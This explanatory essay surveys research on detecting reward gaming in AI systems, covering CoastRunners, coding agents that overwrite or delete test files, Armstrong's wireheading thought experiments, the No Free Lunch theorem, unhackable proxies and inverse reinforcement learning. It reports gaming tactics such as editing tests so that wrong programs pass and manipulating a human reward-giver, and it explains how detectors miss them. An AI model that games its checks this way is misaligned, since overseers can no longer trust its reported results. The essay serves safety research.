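# Can Reward Gaming Be Detected Without an Independent Account of Value?

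## What reward gaming is and what a detector must decide

Reward gaming is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training while doing badly at what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system receives a numerical score, called a reward, for what it does and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they score something easier to measure, and the system sometimes finds a way to raise the score without doing the job. Researchers disagree about how much information about the real goal a detector needs, and whether that information has to come from outside the reward.

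The reward function is the rule or learned model that scores a system's behaviour in training. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and training changes it. A trajectory is the record of actions and results from one attempt at a task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's value as the average total reward it earns over a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less. Every reward function therefore ranks policies by this average.

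The intended objective, or true reward, is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a reward function that stands in for the intended objective but only partly agrees with it. The two can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders, so training can increase the proxy reward while reducing the true reward. This is called reward gaming, reward hacking or specification gaming. The conference version of the paper by Skalse and colleagues changes the term used in the title, which becomes *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

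### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The aim, as most people understand it, is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that these points would reflect the racing well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The points were a proxy for the intended objective of finishing the race.

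Reward gaming can happen even when the proxy is generally good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the race as a case where the observed and true rewards agree on most trajectories and differ only in the loop.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a DeepMind paper by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), has a miniature version of the boat race in which the sums are easiest to see. The boat moves on a small square track, loses 1 point per move, and gains 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise. A lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrow tiles, so a boat that laps the track gains 3 points on every second move. So does a boat that repeatedly steps back off one arrow tile and forward onto it again. After 100 moves, both have about 50 points. The designers want clockwise laps, and the boat that steps back and forth scores zero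 on the separate performance function they use to measure them, which the agent never sees.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on the tile reward alone discovers the trick unaided. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could be expected to know that shuttling is not an equally valid way of earning the reward. Anyone trying to detect the trick has the same problem, because the 50 points look the same whether or not the boat earned them by shuttling.

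### Four trajectories of a coding agent

Much of the current work on detection concerns language models that write software, so the running example here is a coding agent. It receives a programming problem, writes a program, and earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) examines how agents behave in a similar setting, but doesn't train them on the results. For each of 154 hard problems, the agent gets a folder containing the problem statement, a file for its solution, a file of test cases, and the script that runs the tests. It can read, edit and run all of them.

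Suppose, for simplicity, that the true score is also either 1 or 0, depending on whether the program solves the problem. Four trajectories then cover the possibilities.

| What happens | Proxy score | True score | Reward gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a correct program, and it passes | 1 | 1 | No |
| The agent makes an honest attempt, gets it wrong, and fails | 0 | 0 | No |
| The agent overwrites the tests so that a wrong program passes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
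| The agent writes a correct program, and a faulty test rejects it | 0 | 1 | No |

The correct program and the overwritten tests have the same proxy score, so no rule that looks only at that score can tell them apart. Flagging a score of 1 would flag the honest agent, and accepting it would let the overwritten tests through. Tracking the pass rate over the course of training does not help, because both learning and gaming raise it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, call a pass ambiguous for this reason. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same problem in mathematics, where a flawed checker can give a valid proof and a fabricated one exactly the same score.

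Faulty tests, the case in the last row, are common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems from a widely used coding benchmark and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation that the description never mentions, so a correct fix without that function fails. A strong model had not solved these 138 problems consistently, so the rate surely overstates how common flaws are in the full set of 500. But even if every other problem is sound, about one in six of the 500 is flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that roughly 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. OpenAI has since withdrawn its endorsement,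 as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

When a bad test rejects a correct program, the proxy has failed, but the agent hasn't gamed it. A detector that flagged every disagreement between proxy and truth would wrongly flag this case, so a detector must also check whether the proxy's score is too high or too low.

Tests can also be too easy. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of 100 problems from that benchmark. The most common fault was leniency, and many tests barely checked the required behaviour. An agent can then submit a wrong program in good faith and receive a 1. The outcome is the same (1, 0) as in the case of the overwritten tests, and training rewards it just as much, but most people would hesitate to call it cheating.

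That hesitation points to a disagreement over what counts as reward gaming. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses two detection channels, which rely on different evidence and can disagree. An outcome-based verdict depends on what the agent submitted, while an act-based verdict depends on what it did. Under the act-based verdict, altering a test assertion counts whatever the result, but merely reading the test files does not. Gabor and colleagues found a case where the two verdicts differ. Google's Gemini agent modified the test script before its last run, yet its program was correct even by the original script. They counted this as reward hacking, although it is an ordinary (1, 1) in the table.

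In a narrower usage, "tampering" means corrupting the process that generates the reward, and "gaming" covers only the remaining cases. Overwriting tests would then be tampering, and circling in the lagoon would be gaming. Skalse and colleagues find this distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the effects of tampering show up in the state that it scores. The broad sense of "gaming" is the useful one for detection. It covers any behaviour that gets a high proxy score but does badly on the intended objective.

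### Detectors and their two errors

A detector is any procedure that takes a trajectory, and sometimes the system's internal states, and returns a verdict on whether the system gamed the reward. A judge is a detector that uses a language model to read the trajectory. A probe is a small classifier that reads the system's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output). The verdict can have more than two possible values. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, takes the agent's code changes and the transcript of its work, if there is one, and records each suspicious pattern as clean, suspicious, confirmed or unavailable.

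A detector can make a false alarm, which is a flag on a trajectory that involved no gaming, or a miss, which is a gamed trajectory that it doesn't flag. It can avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing and all misses by flagging everything, so the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

Gabor and colleagues tried three detectors side by side, and each erred in its own fashion:

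- They held back up to 30 percent of the test cases and ran them after the agent had finished. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is suspect. This raised false alarms on honest programs that overlooked a rare case, and it let through three of Claude Code's shortcut programs, which happened to pass the hidden tests too.
- They checked for edits to the test files. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after writing a correct program, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up, and the check flagged that as well.
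- They gave a judge the problem statement and the final program. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 in this role raised one false alarm and had no known misses.

The judge's record is good, but it rests on only 12 confirmed cases of gaming or similar misbehaviour, and the researchers did not review every program that the detectors passed. Results are worse on harder material. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models on 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them benign. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged trajectories one at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several, on a measure that both false alarms and misses lower.

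When gaming is rare, most of a detector's flags can be mistakes. Suppose that 10 trajectories in 1,000 involve gaming, and that a detector misses one gamed trajectory in ten and wrongly flags one honest trajectory in twenty. It flags 9 gamed trajectories and about 50 honest ones, so more than four flags in five are wrong. Acting on those flags can mean throwing out honest work. Hu and colleagues found that agents they had assigned to screen out gamed code also rejected genuine solutions. The consequences of such errors change if designers make the detector's verdict part of the reward.

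### "Independent" and "account of value"

Whether anyone can detect reward gaming without an independent account of value depends on two demands, and it is easy to run them together.

"Independent" means not derived from the reward under examination. Rerunning the same tests adds nothing, because a program that exploits their gaps will pass again. An engineer's fresh reading of the problem is fully independent. Hidden tests are partly independent. The agent has not seen them, but they come from the same collection as the visible tests and can share their gaps, which is how the three shortcut programs passed both. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Reward Hacking Detection* warns that independent verification may take as many resources as the original task.

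"Account of value" means information about what is good or wanted, and it comes in four grades.

The most demanding account of value is a full ranking of outcomes, which determines which of any two results is better. Examples are the hidden performance function in the miniature boat race and the true reward in the theory of Skalse and colleagues. They need the true reward even to define an "unhackable" proxy, which is one where a higher expected proxy score never brings a lower expected true score. With a full ranking, detection is little more than comparing two numbers, but hardly anyone has such a ranking outside toy problems.

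A weaker grade consists of verdicts on only some outcomes, such as that this program is correct or that lap was a good one. Hidden tests provide verdicts of this kind. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of feedback on the boat agent's runs might have been enough to stop the circling. Everitt and colleagues consider a related assumption, that the designers have made sure the observed reward is the true one in certain safe states, such as when the agent is back in its laboratory.

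A detector can also rely on a trusted source without a list of verdicts. Nearly all human players try to finish the race, so an observer could notice that a circling boat is unusual without having written down what racing is for. The human players serve as a reference policy, one whose behaviour people trust or at least know. Relying on a judge is also a way of trusting a source, to the extent that people accept its interpretation of the task without checking.

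The least demanding grade consists of facts about how the reward is computed. A particular script produces the score, and editing that script can raise the score without improving the program. The file-edit check uses only these facts. It is debatable whether they amount to an account of value, because treating the edit as an offence also requires the claim that the designers wanted the score to come from the original script. When Gemini deleted files, the check could detect that a file was missing, but without a similar claim about what the designers wanted, it could not distinguish tidying from cheating.

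Views differ over which of these grades detection requires. Some hold that every detector contains a model of what is wanted, acknowledged or not, and is only as good as that model. Others think a few trusted verdicts or a decent reference policy are enough. Some researchers look for marks that gaming itself leaves behind, hoping to detect it from facts about the scoring and the behaviour alone. Still others would build the check into the objective from the start, which moves the account of value to a different place and leaves open how much of one the designers must supply.

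## The view that every detector needs a model of value

Some people think nobody can detect reward gaming without an account of value. An example from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows why. Developers ask a human tester to press a button whenever their AI seems to behave well, and the button is the AI's only source of reward. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, a word that first meant stimulating a brain's pleasure centres directly and now also covers AI systems that seize control of their own reward signal.

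Now suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the inspector out of the building as soon as possible. Getting the button pressed achieves that, so the AI has done what its owners wanted, though its software and behaviour are the same as before. Armstrong concludes that wireheading is not a natural category, and that behaviour counts as wireheading only relative to somebody's goal.

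The same switch works on the coding agent. If a firm hires the agent to fix a bug, overwriting the tests is cheating. If a security team hires it to find out whether an agent could overwrite the tests, then overwriting them is the job. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Behaviour is reward gaming only if it earns a high proxy score and does badly on the intended objective.
2. The same trajectory, with the same proxy score, can do badly on one intended objective and well on another.
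3. A detector that examines only the trajectory, the score and the system's internal states returns the same verdict whichever objective the designers had.
4. That verdict is wrong for at least one of those objectives.
5. A reliable detector must therefore use information about the intended objective, whether or not its builders realise that they have put it there.

Step 1 is a definition that people who build detectors generally accept. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) and *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) both propose new detectors and define reward hacking as poor performance on a true reward that is often unavailable.

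Step 3 is more open to challenge. Armstrong stipulates that the software is the same in both cases, but a system that understood its owners might have different internal states when it dealt with an unwelcome inspector. A detector could then infer the owners' wishes from those states. It would still be using information about what the owners want, only from a different source, so the objection does not refute step 5.

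The argument also applies to ordinary instructions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as the proxy and the user's intent as the true reward. The intent includes requirements that the user never stated. It also includes alternatives that the user considered and rejected without keeping a record, which can't be recovered by rereading the prompt.

### Taking over the measuring system

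Armstrong later tried to define wireheading more precisely. *Defining AI wireheading* describes an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, or takes over the world's barometers and fixes them at a high reading. It is also wireheading if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Armstrong thinks it is not wireheading if it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because the air pressure really would go up, even though the result would be terrible.

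His definition starts from a goal, which may be implicit, and a narrow channel that people use to measure progress towards it. "Narrow" means that the channel is much smaller than what it measures, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere. An agent wireheads if it manipulates the channel instead of pursuing the goal, and the channel stops measuring the goal as a result.

A detector could check that a barometer is small without knowing what anybody wants, but the barometer is a measuring channel only because somebody cares about the air outside it. If the owners were competing to produce the highest barometer reading and didn't care how, the AI that seized the barometers would be serving them well. Armstrong makes this point himself about an AI that competes for a score in a game.

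The size comparison also may not settle every case. The domes could grow and merge until one dome covered the planet, and pumping air into it would no longer count as wireheading. Armstrong infers that some intermediate cases must be ambiguous. A commenter on the post replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the ambiguous cases might never arise.

A detector built on this definition would also miss a lot of reward gaming. It would not flag the carbon dioxide case, and it would probably not flag the circling boat in CoastRunners either. Armstrong doubts that the boat took over a narrow channel, since hitting targets was its task and its world contains little else. He thinks the same trick in a corner of a much richer game, such as SimCity, would look more like wireheading. So the definition needs some knowledge of the goal, and even then it catches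 only some of the reward gaming that a detector is meant to find.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues had already proved a mathematical version of the argument. They begin with a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward for each state. To make this a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, they add a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

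One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1 in the shower state, and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works. "Corruption" here covers badly chosen rewards, like the boat's, as well as broken sensors.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures a policy's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that environment. Because an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, the paper uses worst-case regret over all the environments it might be in. The paper's No Free Lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

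The proof pairs each environment with one whose true reward is reversed, so that a state worth 0.8 becomes worth 0.2. It also changes the corruption function so that every state still shows the same observed reward. The new function does to a true reward of $x$ whatever the old one did to $1-x$. Because every function is possible, the agent might be in the reversed environment. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way.

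Suppose that the agent's policy collects an expected true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original environment. It must then collect $t-G$ in the reversed one. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The best policy for the reversed environment is the one that was worst in the original, and it collects $t-m$. The agent's regret is therefore

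- $M-G$ in the original environment, and
- $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$ in the reversed one.

These two regrets add up to $M-m$ whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. If the original environment is chosen to make $M-m$ as large as possible, then $M-m$ is the greatest regret any policy could have, and the agent's worst-case regret is at least half of it.

The coding agent, for example, receives a score of 1 both for writing a correct program and for overwriting the tests. If the true scores of these two outcomes were swapped, someone who saw only the observed reward could not detect the difference.

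| What the agent does | Observed reward | True reward, ordinary world | True reward, reversed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct program | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overwrites the tests | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent writes a correct program with probability $p$ and otherwise overwrites the tests, its regret is $1-p$ in the ordinary world and $p$ in the reversed one. The larger of these is always at least $1/2$, so in the worst case the agent can do no better than choose between the two actions by tossing a fair coin.

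The theorem is about agents, but the pairing also applies to detectors. A detector that flags the overwritten tests and passes the correct program makes no errors in the ordinary world and two in the reversed world. If it flags both, or neither, it makes one error in each world. The errors in the two worlds always add to two, because a verdict that is right in one world is wrong in the other. A detector with no further information therefore misjudges at least one of the two trajectories in the less favourable world.

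People know that the reversed world is absurd for almost any real programming task because they know why programmers run tests. The observed rewards don't rule it out. Everitt and colleagues describe the robot's position in the same way. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the cake reward is the corrupt one.

They do not find the theorem surprising. If every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one, so nobody could learn anything from it. They take the theorem as a reason to state what the connection is.

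A second theorem shows that assuming corruption is rare is not enough. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that most of the risky states have a reasonably high true reward. Even with these simplifications, an agent that pursues observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, and so can a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. With ten risky states, each can lose an average of 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

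Two corrupt states are enough to cause this. The careful agent explores, settles on the state that its evidence favours, and stays there. But it could have seen the same rewards in an environment where that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. The theorem shows only that some sets of environments have this property, and for the careful agent it excludes some very even-handed starting beliefs. Still, knowing that few scores are wrong does little to help an agent that cannot find out which ones.

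The designers also could not assume that the scores are only slightly wrong, because in the shower and lagoon examples the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero. Everitt and colleagues find a way around the problem with decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state's reward without being in that state.

### When a proxy can be safe

Designers would have less need of a detector if they could find a proxy that never misled them. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and they ask when such a proxy exists. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. A proxy equivalent to the true reward is unhackable, and so is a trivial one, though a trivial proxy cannot guide training.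 The interesting proxies would be unhackable but neither equivalent to the true reward nor trivial.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose that each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. It gives a clean kitchen the same reward as no cleaning at all, but it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

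This depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If it can act at random, the good proxy fails. A robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the first robot's score is higher under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

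Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set of policies includes some policy and every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, any nontrivial unhackable proxy must be equivalent to the true reward.

The proof is easiest for policies that can depend on everything that has happened so far. If a non-trivial proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. An agent can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start and following the chosen one throughout. Suppose a third policy has the same true reward as a mixture with a 40 percent chance of the best policy, but the same proxy reward as a mixture with a 60 percent chance. The 50 percent mixture is then better than the third policy by the true reward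 and worse by the proxy, contradicting the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so both measures put all policies in the same order.

The proof is harder for policies that depend only on the current state, because an agent can't mix them in this way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer proof that is easier to picture. At any policy, each reward function has a direction in which a small change improves the policy fastest. Two reward functions are equivalent if these directions agree at every policy, and if they differ anywhere, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other.

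Considering only good policies doesn't help. The set of policies whose reward is within some small margin of the maximum contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies, so the result still applies to an agent that almost always does the right thing but acts with a little randomness.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. They include the set of all deterministic policies, since Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues originally stated that if at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the policies' visit counts must also not all lie on a single line. Visit counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state, usually with later visits counting for less.

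A set of two policies shows why. Two points always lie on a line, and a reward function can only rank one policy higher, rank the other higher, or rank them equally. A nontrivial proxy must rank one higher. If it ranks them in the same order as the true reward, the two reward functions are equivalent, and if it ranks them in the opposite order, the two are hackable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard the correction as minor, since the condition is easy to meet in practice and the original proof otherwise stands.

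The exception is less useful to a designer than it sounds, because building a safe proxy the way the proof does requires the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward function at the first tie is the safe proxy. Similarly, the main theorem implies that a proxy safe for every policy in an open set must already rank policies as the designers would, and checking that it does requires their ranking.

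People sometimes overstate the theorem. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* reports that a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant, so every non-trivial proxy has exploits. That can't be right, because an exact copy of a non-constant true reward is unhackable. Its summary also leaves out the exception for finite sets of policies. The abstract of the paper by Skalse and colleagues omits the case where the two reward functions are equivalent, too.

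Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to reward gaming in training. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on deliberately imperfect proxies and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. The definition of hackability also covers behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true score. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would make its proxy hackable, though designers need not worry about finding this behaviour in training.

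Researchers have proposed less strict definitions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. This definition compares only two policies instead of every pair, but it still requires some knowledge of which is truly better.

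### Reading value off behaviour

If detectors need information about value, perhaps they could get it by watching people. It seems easy, for instance, to infer from how people play CoastRunners that finishing the race matters. Inverse reinforcement learning makes such inferences systematically, by looking for a reward function that would explain the behaviour of a person or other agent. It usually assumes that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones.

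Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* how much depends on that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skill, bias and irrationality. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task easier by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

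Even then, the behaviour is compatible with any reward function at all. For each one, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The racers could have any of these combinations:

- They want to win, and they are good at racing.
- They want to lose, and they are so bad at losing that they drive towards the finish line every time.
- They want nothing, and they drive round the course out of habit.
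- They want to make each particular movement for its own sake, and they are very good at making it.

Watching the racers further will not separate these four, because they all predict the same behaviour everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues. An agent that tries to serve a person from behaviour alone has hardly any guarantee, the same as one that sees arbitrarily corrupted rewards. They also connect it with David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can settle how they ought to be without a further assumption.

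Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we cannot choose between the explanations of the racers by picking the simplest, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data. This answers the objection that the first explanation is better because it is simpler than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

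Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. Adding a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it takes very little extra code, and so does adding a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation that fits. The reverse of the sensible explanation is hardly longer, because it only requires a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants to win from someone who wants to lose but always chooses the actions worst for that goal.

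The result holds only for programming languages that are reasonable in a sense Armstrong and Mindermann define, because program length depends on the language, and in a contrived one the sensible explanation could be the shortest. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is usually longer than the empty ones. They argue for this informally, on the grounds that an explanation people would accept has to include the exact strength of each human bias, as well as judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person over time.

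They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

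Looking inside Alice's head might help. If she were a computer program that estimated her chances from the cards alone, it would seem clear that she wanted the money. But an observer would have to be confident that a variable with a name like "card estimate" really is an estimate based on the cards. Probing a neural network requires a similar interpretation, because somebody has to decide what the network's activations represent. In practice, people would watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knew what Bob held. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would settle the matter for most people, but only because people already assume a great deal about how others think.

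Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them will be enough and that data can supply the rest. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone.

Knowing something about the planner doesn't always solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider agents that, as behavioural research suggests of people, do not discount future rewards at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate find that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can represent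 human values at all, which raises the further problem of whether people have a settled account of value to find.

### How much the argument proves

The argument from paired worlds establishes that a detector needs some information besides the reward. It is much less clear how much it needs, or whether that information has to resemble a model of value at all.

The No Free Lunch theorem is so strong partly because it treats every possible corruption equally. In its worst-case analysis, a world where programmers want broken software counts as much as ours, though any engineer would dismiss it immediately. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the engineer is relying on knowledge of what programmers want. But the defender then concedes that very ordinary knowledge can be enough to exclude the worlds that make detection impossible.

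The definition of reward gaming also doesn't show that every detector needs a model of value. It determines which verdicts are correct, but a detector can reach correct verdicts from evidence that is not itself about value. A smoke alarm can detect a fire without a model of what people could lose in it. Likewise, gaming might leave some trace in a system's reasoning or internal states that a detector could learn to recognise. The best reply in defence of the view is that somebody must first show that the trace goes with gaming, which requires a set of cases where people already know which trajectories were gamed. Researchers do need such cases to build and test the detector, but the detector may not need to evaluate each new trajectory in the same way.

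The importance of this view also depends on what counts as a model of value. The check for edited test files needs only one claim about what designers want. If that claim counts as a model of value, then every useful detector has one, but a designer learns very little from this about what to build. If a model of value has to rank all possible outcomes, the view would be important, but none of these theorems supports it. Armstrong asks only for a partial specification of values, and he extends even that claim cautiously to other safety problems.

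How much a detector must know about value depends largely on how many trajectories each piece of knowledge covers, and that varies from task to task. Suppose a task has twenty kinds of trajectory, all with the same high proxy score, and each is either good or bad. There are then about a million ways to assign the true scores. One trusted verdict on one kind of trajectory halves that number and reveals nothing about the other nineteen. But if ten of the kinds involve overwriting the tests, and the designers can say that overwriting the tests is always bad, that one rule reduces the million possibilities to 1,024.

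## The view that partial knowledge of value is enough

Designers who can't rank every outcome may still know something that settles many cases at once, such as the rule against overwriting tests. Several researchers have proved that a modest assumption of this kind is enough to reveal the true reward, or at least to limit the damage from a bad proxy. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't rule out these results, because their assumptions exclude most of the worlds that the theorem allows. Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

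### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. The shower short-circuits the household robot's sensor, and the robot has no other way to learn the reward for standing there, so it can't discover that the reading is false. This is why even the careful agent of Everitt and colleagues, which aims at the true reward, can suffer close to the maximum regret.

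With decoupled feedback, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value. Whether a report is corrupted now depends on where the robot receives it, whichever state it describes. A broken sensor in the shower therefore doesn't affect what the robot learns about the shower while in the kitchen.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each truly worth either 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In both states it receives the same report, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If the report were wrong, both states would be corrupt, so the agent can be certain that the report is correct. An ordinary agent would see only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second, and could not check either.

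| True rewards of the two states | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Possible, if the second state is corrupt | Impossible |
| 0 and 1 | Possible | Certain |
| 1 and 0 | Impossible, as both would be corrupt | Impossible |
| 1 and 1 | Possible, if the first state is corrupt | Impossible |

The general theorem assumes that at most $n$ states are corrupt. An agent can then learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known to be safe or from more than $2n$ states. The agent can trust a report from a safe state. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, which must be right because at most $n$ of the reports are wrong and the correct ones all agree.

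The two-state example doesn't meet this condition, since one possible corrupt state requires three observers. It works because the two reports happen to agree. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one state was corrupt, but not which.

When the condition holds, the same careful agent's average regret per step falls to zero in the long run. The theorem shows only that learning takes a finite time on average. With ten states, four actions and an average journey of at most five steps between any two states, the bound in the proof comes to about 21 billion steps. The proof relies on random wandering, so a sensible agent should learn much faster.

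Engineers could apply the same idea to the coding agent by copying its finished program to a clean machine and running the original tests there. If the agent has overwritten the tests in its own folder, the two scores will differ, which exposes the gaming. The engineers only have to trust the clean machine and want the score that the original tests would give, so they don't have to rank any programs. But a program that exploits a gap in those tests will still pass.

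The main weakness of cross-checking, as Everitt and colleagues point out, is that without further assumptions an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They think the assumption they add suits faulty sensors, because a sensor fault depends on where the agent is. It suits human misjudgement less well, since a person who misunderstands the task will misreport it wherever the agent is.

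Majority votes have the same problem. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge one program in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 3 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes because they rely on the same misleading problem description, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single reviewer.

Some kinds of feedback also suit cross-checking better than others. Everitt and colleagues are fairly optimistic about a supervisor who evaluates situations when the agent is back in the laboratory, and about stories, which can describe any state and are available in many places. They are less optimistic about watching what a person does, because a person's choice gives information mainly about the states that could come next.

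In one of their examples, a person prefers the first of two states, but the agent's senses fail in the second state, where it always sees the person trying to stay. Nothing it can observe from the first state corrects this impression. If the agent thinks corruption is unlikely, it will conclude that the person prefers the second state and stay there, which results in the greatest possible regret.

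### Sampling from trusted behaviour

For some tasks nobody can supply a safe second report, but many examples exist of behaviour that people accept. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for using these examples, called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Quantilisation limits how much more often an agent can do harm than the behaviour it started from, but it does not detect gaming.

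A quantiliser starts with a reference policy, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and chooses among them at random, in proportion to their original weights. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the reference policy. As $q$ approaches zero, it comes to choose the reference policy's action with the highest proxy score.

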